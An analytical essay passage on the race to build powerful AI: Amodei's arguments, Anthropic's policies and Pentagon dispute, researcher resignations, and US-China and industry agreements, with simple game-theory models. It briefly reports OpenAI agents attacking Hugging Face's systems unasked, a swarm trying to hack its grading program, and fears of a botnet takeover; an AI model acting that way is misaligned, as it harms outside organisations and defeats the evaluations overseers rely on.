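His claim about companies is convincing today, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closely matched. It was weaker in 2015, when Google employed so many leading researchers that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to compete with it. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk, by then hostile to OpenAI, founded xAI. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence, which promised not to release a product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Each new company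 gave the next founders another reason to believe that someone would build AI anyway.

The technology would have arrived without these people. Baidu's researchers had measured scaling in 2017, and Google had invented the transformer. Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models of about GPT-3's size within a year of GPT-3, though they had its example to follow. The commercial race might have started later, because Google had a capable chatbot but held it back until OpenAI released one.

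Amodei's claim about countries is harder to test. Chinese developers are only months behind and would probably continue if the Americans stopped, but they would soon have no stronger models to learn from and would have to lead with far fewer chips. Beijing's plans also show little sign of rushing towards AGI. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a commentary by the UIC Law Library, objects that Amodei treats the commercial race as an outside force of nature.

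He has since moved somewhat closer to his critics. In January he called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was proposing that companies and governments jointly slow it. The first premise is therefore strong for a single company deciding whether to stop, but much weaker for a government that can bind every company at once.

### Does it matter who builds it?

Amodei fears that a government with powerful AI could watch all its citizens and pick out everyone who disagrees with it. It would no longer need to rely on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest such danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

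Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied to the entente proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he called the race to AGI a "suicide race" because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and an AI that nobody controls is as bad for the country that built it as for its rival. He also expected China to speed up if the United States did. Tegmark wanted both countries to develop AI tools that people can control, and to forbid AGI until its makers could prove it safe.

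Amodei and Tegmark agree that people could lose control of AI, but disagree about how likely this is compared with permanent dictatorship. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Which country develops powerful AI first should matter a great deal to someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, but not to someone who thinks it is nearly certain.

Being first also helps only if the winner can keep its models from being stolen. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Amodei's essay about DeepSeek objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately (*Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*). China would still need chips to run them, which supports Amodei's case for export controls but not his case for building quickly.

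The same premise applies to companies. Musk thought Google was reckless, and Anthropic's founders lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Such judgements may be correct, but people can easily persuade themselves that they are the responsible ones. The events of 2026 make the differences between companies look smaller. In the worst incident, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's computer systems without anyone asking them to. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic.

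### Does joining help more than it hurts?

Suppose that the existing developers' AI has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and a more careful newcomer's AI has a lower probability, *q*. The newcomer has a chance *s* of being the developer whose AI turns out to matter. But its arrival puts pressure on the others, which raises their probability of disaster by *d*. Joining reduces the overall risk only if

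*sq* + (1 − *s*)(*p* + *d*) < *p*, which means *d* < *s*(*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

If *p* = 20% and *q* = 10%, a newcomer with a 25% chance of winning does more good than harm only if it raises the others' risk by less than about 3.3 percentage points. With a 50% chance, the limit is 10 points. The newcomer therefore has a reason to get ahead, but doing so also puts the most pressure on everyone else.

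In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried to release ChatGPT first. Holding Claude back did not prevent the race, and Anthropic's existence as a competitor may have helped start it.

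Anthropic then became less restrained. In the spring of 2023 it told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to TechCrunch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests for which Anthropic published results. Anthropic could not have raised the money it needed while staying well behind its rivals, so it gave up its original caution about the frontier.

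Researchers may also have joined the race for money, though Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes greed a less likely motive for them. They could still have been driven by ambition, or have found it hard, as most people would, to conclude that their own company should not exist.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks Anthropic makes other companies safer mainly through what he calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a company's good practices to avoid losing employees and customers. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

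The best evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which the company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to stop training if it could not make them safe enough. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, which also influenced regulation, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

Companies had reasons besides competition to publish such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would do so by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its policy that month, 17 months after Anthropic. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on LessWrong, comments that such a race is "not a very fast one". It also points out that encouraging companies to be safer is different from ensuring that none of them is unsafe. If one careless developer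 could cause a disaster, the lowest level of care among developers matters more than the average.

Companies are also more likely to copy cheap practices than expensive ones. Filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing such filters, and concludes that no company can solve this problem alone.

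Stopping training would cost Anthropic far more than running a filter, and in February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to stop. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company was giving up "tying [ourselves] to the mast" in favour of more flexible responses. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not honour, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

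Kaplan's reasoning repeats the first premise, that stopping helps nobody while others continue. This makes it hard to keep the safety promise Amodei wrote in November, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By Kaplan's reasoning, stopping would not help even then if others continued.

### Working for the Pentagon

Anyone who believes democracies must have the best AI will find it hard to refuse to work for their armed forces. Google's researchers did refuse in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. The letter said that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned. The contract was small, but Google staff had forecast in internal emails that such work could bring in $250 million a year. Google let the contract expire and promised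 not to build AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work.

In February 2025 Google dropped the promise. Demis Hassabis, who had obtained a ban on military uses when he sold DeepMind to Google, explained the change in a blog post with another executive, James Manyika. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". The previous year, about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, had signed a letter against military contracts. The protesters of 2018 could threaten Google with the loss of people it could hardly replace, but by 2025 its rivals were taking military contracts and executives could present such work as a duty.

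Anthropic had chosen to work with the Pentagon, forming a partnership with Palantir in 2024 and winning a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Critics of Amodei's January essay held this against him, The Decoder reported. Anthropic barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until February 27 to agree, and Amodei refused.

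That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related government order.

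Anthropic's rivals could replace it at once, which supports the argument that someone will do it anyway. But the dispute is also some of the best evidence for a race to the top. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit limits on domestic surveillance to its contract.

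The dispute also exposed a gap in Amodei's plan. A company that helps its country win the race does not get to decide how the country then uses AI. Amodei had written in January that democracies should have AI for their defence "carefully and within limits", and a month later an elected government punished his company for insisting on limits.

### Researchers between two countries

For many researchers, taking part in the state rivalry was not much of a choice. MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, traced the careers of people whose papers NeurIPS had accepted, roughly the top fifth of the field:

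| Share of top AI researchers who | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| worked in China | 11% | 28% |

American institutions depend heavily on researchers from China. In 2022, 38% of their top researchers had earned a first degree in China and 37% in the United States. China has also become better at training and keeping its own. A Stanford study of about 200 DeepSeek researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad.

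The US government made some of these people feel unwelcome. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to prosecute spying and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022, conceding that it had created a perception of bias. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities that winter, and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

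Some Chinese AI researchers thought about leaving the United States, but few of the leading ones seem to have left. Matt Sheehan and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. High salaries and the best chips probably outweighed the fear, at least for people who already had jobs there. The figures do not include students who decided not to come.

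In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had done so. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That month Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude for less than a year, left for Google DeepMind. He wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" accounted for about 40% of his decision, and that he thought most of his colleagues also disagreed with it. A different Yao Shunyu left OpenAI around the same time and became Tencent's chief AI scientist.

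Beijing has mostly restricted people by keeping them at home. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, officials barred two founders of Manus from leaving China while they reviewed its sale to Meta. Engineers who cannot travel have fewer chances to learn whether their counterparts are really racing.

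### What does leaving achieve?

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he did not accuse the company of behaving badly. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Other researchers left their employers in protest. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks, so his departure strengthened a competitor. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

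Jacob Coxon's departure attracted more attention than any of these. After three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no other company to be as careful. More than 100 million people saw the post within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to Fortune (2026).

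Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. This made him more credible, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead.

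Coxon had revealed no wrongdoing, as critics pointed out. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, Fortune (2026) reported. But two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic then confirmed much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

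Hubinger and Marks can defend staying. If every worried researcher left, the least worried people would build the most powerful systems, and nobody inside could tell the public what was happening. But a company can point to worried employees as proof that it is careful, and their work improves its products. One resignation hardly slows a company that can hire a replacement, so resigning mainly affects public opinion. Coxon's post gave Senator Bernie Sanders an occasion to announce a bill to pause AI development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

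Researchers have had much more power when they acted together. Google employees ended the company's part in Project Maven with a petition and a few resignations. OpenAI's staff were even more effective in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. They had restored the man who was leading the company's expansion, when many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

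In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI research. They asked for tools and did not threaten to leave. Their bargaining power may also be shrinking, because AI does a growing share of the work of building the next model, and a company that needs fewer researchers would lose less if they walked out.

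## What has been tried to restrain the race?

Researchers, companies and governments have tried several times since 2023 to restrain the race, but none of the resulting agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The agreements mostly commit companies to test their models and governments to hold talks. US export controls hold back China, which did not agree to them. In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival instead of competing with it, but it has never acted on that promise.

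### From the pause letter to the nuclear statement

In an open letter published on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 30,000 others eventually signed. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter was published. The letter was not binding, and no leading developer paused. The proposed limit was also hard to apply because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret, and other companies could not be sure whether their next model would exceed the limit.

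Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory work, but governments could have used the time to set up institutes for testing frontier models, which they lacked, and to seek an agreement while there were fewer competitors.

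In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate in studying the risks but accepted no limits on AI development. On the second day a smaller group of countries, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should be able to test models before release. The summit's most lasting results were the testing institutes that Britain and the United States announced around that time. The diplomatic consensus had weakened by the Paris summit of February 2025, where China signed the final declaration but the United States and Britain refused.

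Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also arranged direct talks. Their officials met in Geneva for one day, May 14, 2024, with Tarun Chhabra co-leading the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, neither country was planning to give that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them. It gave neither side a way to check that the other was complying. It also did not cover early-warning systems, where a faulty AI could mislead the person who decides.

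### Amodei's plan to slow down

The most detailed proposal for slowing the race came from Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was one of the leading competitors. In September 2026 he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that, since about that summer, AI had been doing so much of the work of building the next AI that progress had become drastically faster. He was also alarmed by a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it.

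The attack did little damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
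2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei added that Washington should seek an agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits so that AI could not fully take over its own improvement. He still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

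One objection to slowing down is that it would help China. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. If American developers worked at half speed while the Chinese, who are about seven months behind, continued at full speed, the Chinese would catch up after 14 months, and the Americans would have gained only seven extra months. The gain might be somewhat larger, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. But coordination among democracies probably cannot provide the time Amodei wants unless China also slows down or falls much further behind. This helps explain why he wants to keep the chip controls.

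President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Others doubt that companies should supervise themselves. Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably send them away, just as Google stopped convening DeepMind's ethics board. Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those officials. He accepts part of this criticism, since he wants governments to require embedded evaluators across the whole industry.

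The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to an essay by Amodei, argues that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance must extend beyond a few friendly countries. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The countries most exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons would help set the standards. Such a body would be fairer to countries that bear the risks without building the models, but it could do little without the United States, whose government rejects the idea.

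### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi took a small step towards coordination when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. A White House fact sheet announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the risks and benefits of AI in general (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents.

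*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". If runaway agents from an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the US government, and a quick warning through the channel could prevent retaliation. But the fact sheet did not define an incident. Two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also has reasons to keep quiet, because a warning could reveal both a failure and an ability its rival did not know about.

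Neither Trump nor Xi announced any inspections or limits on training or releasing models. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that their summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

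The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but how much broader is unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. A rule for every decision would affect a warship's automatic defences, which may have to fire before a sailor can react. One limited to major operations might change very little, since governments already expect people to order those.

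The official Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi's more general call for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

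The rivalry continued during the talks. The new American rule on renting chips took effect on the day of the meeting, and Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thought Xi had aimed "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

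### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Trump preferred to leave safety to the companies. On September 29, three days after Xi went home, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

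The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. On December 3 they agreed on dates with his officials, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls.
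- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. Its board committee "will aim" to meet by the same day to review compliance.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description is more accurate. An auditor hired to assess a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day, and the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers, which is evidence against relying on companies to police themselves. But the accord has an advantage over a promise by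 a single company, because the main American competitors accepted the same duties at the same time and none of them loses much ground to the others by carrying them out.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call covers more countries than the White House Accord, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

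### Why is it so hard to slow down together?

This table shows the difficulty. Suppose each country can either slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

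Both countries prefer slowing down together (3 each) to racing together (1 each). But the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China slows, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is related to the Oxford model of competing teams but simpler.

Verification can change the result. Suppose both countries promise to slow down, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time for the other side to resume racing. Cheating is then worth

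½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5

which is less than the 3 that a country gets by keeping its promise. The country that slows down alone now gets 0.5 on average instead of 0. That is still worse than the 1 it would get by racing, so each country needs some confidence in the other. With these numbers, slowing down is the better choice for a country that sees at least an even chance that its rival will do the same.

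Inspectors could begin by counting chips. If a single training run were limited to 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need about 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, for 96 days to reach the limit. These chips would draw more than 30 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But if better methods keep cutting the necessary computation to a third each year, about 3,300 chips could produce an equally good model in the same time two years later. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres, and smugglers have already moved many chips to places nobody has recorded. Agents that do AI research would be even harder to detect, because the chips running them look much like chips answering customers' questions when viewed from outside.

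With a secure lead, the United States would no longer need to race out of fear. If it were far enough ahead to slow down for a while and still finish first, slowing down alone might be worth 2 to it instead of 0. It might still be tempted to race while China slowed, because that would be worth 4. China also has little reason to sign an agreement that makes its disadvantage permanent. Amodei wants both a secure lead and Beijing's cooperation, but the chip controls that support the lead make cooperation harder to get.

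Max Tegmark, who calls the race to AGI a suicide race, would say that a payoff of 4 for racing alone is far too high. If it were less than the 3 each country gets when both slow down, both would want to slow down as long as they expected the other to do so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh would object that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI, so the United States is reacting to a choice that China has not made. If he is right, an agreement would be easier to reach, because Beijing would be giving up something it was not trying to get. The United States would still have some reason to fear slowing down, because Chinese companies will keep improving their models for commercial reasons and could catch up.

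The table also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Xi can probably make Chinese developers slow down. Trump's government has shown that it can cut foreigners off from an American model within days, but it has left the pace of development to the companies. It would probably need a law like the one Amodei has outlined before it could promise Beijing that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all slow down.
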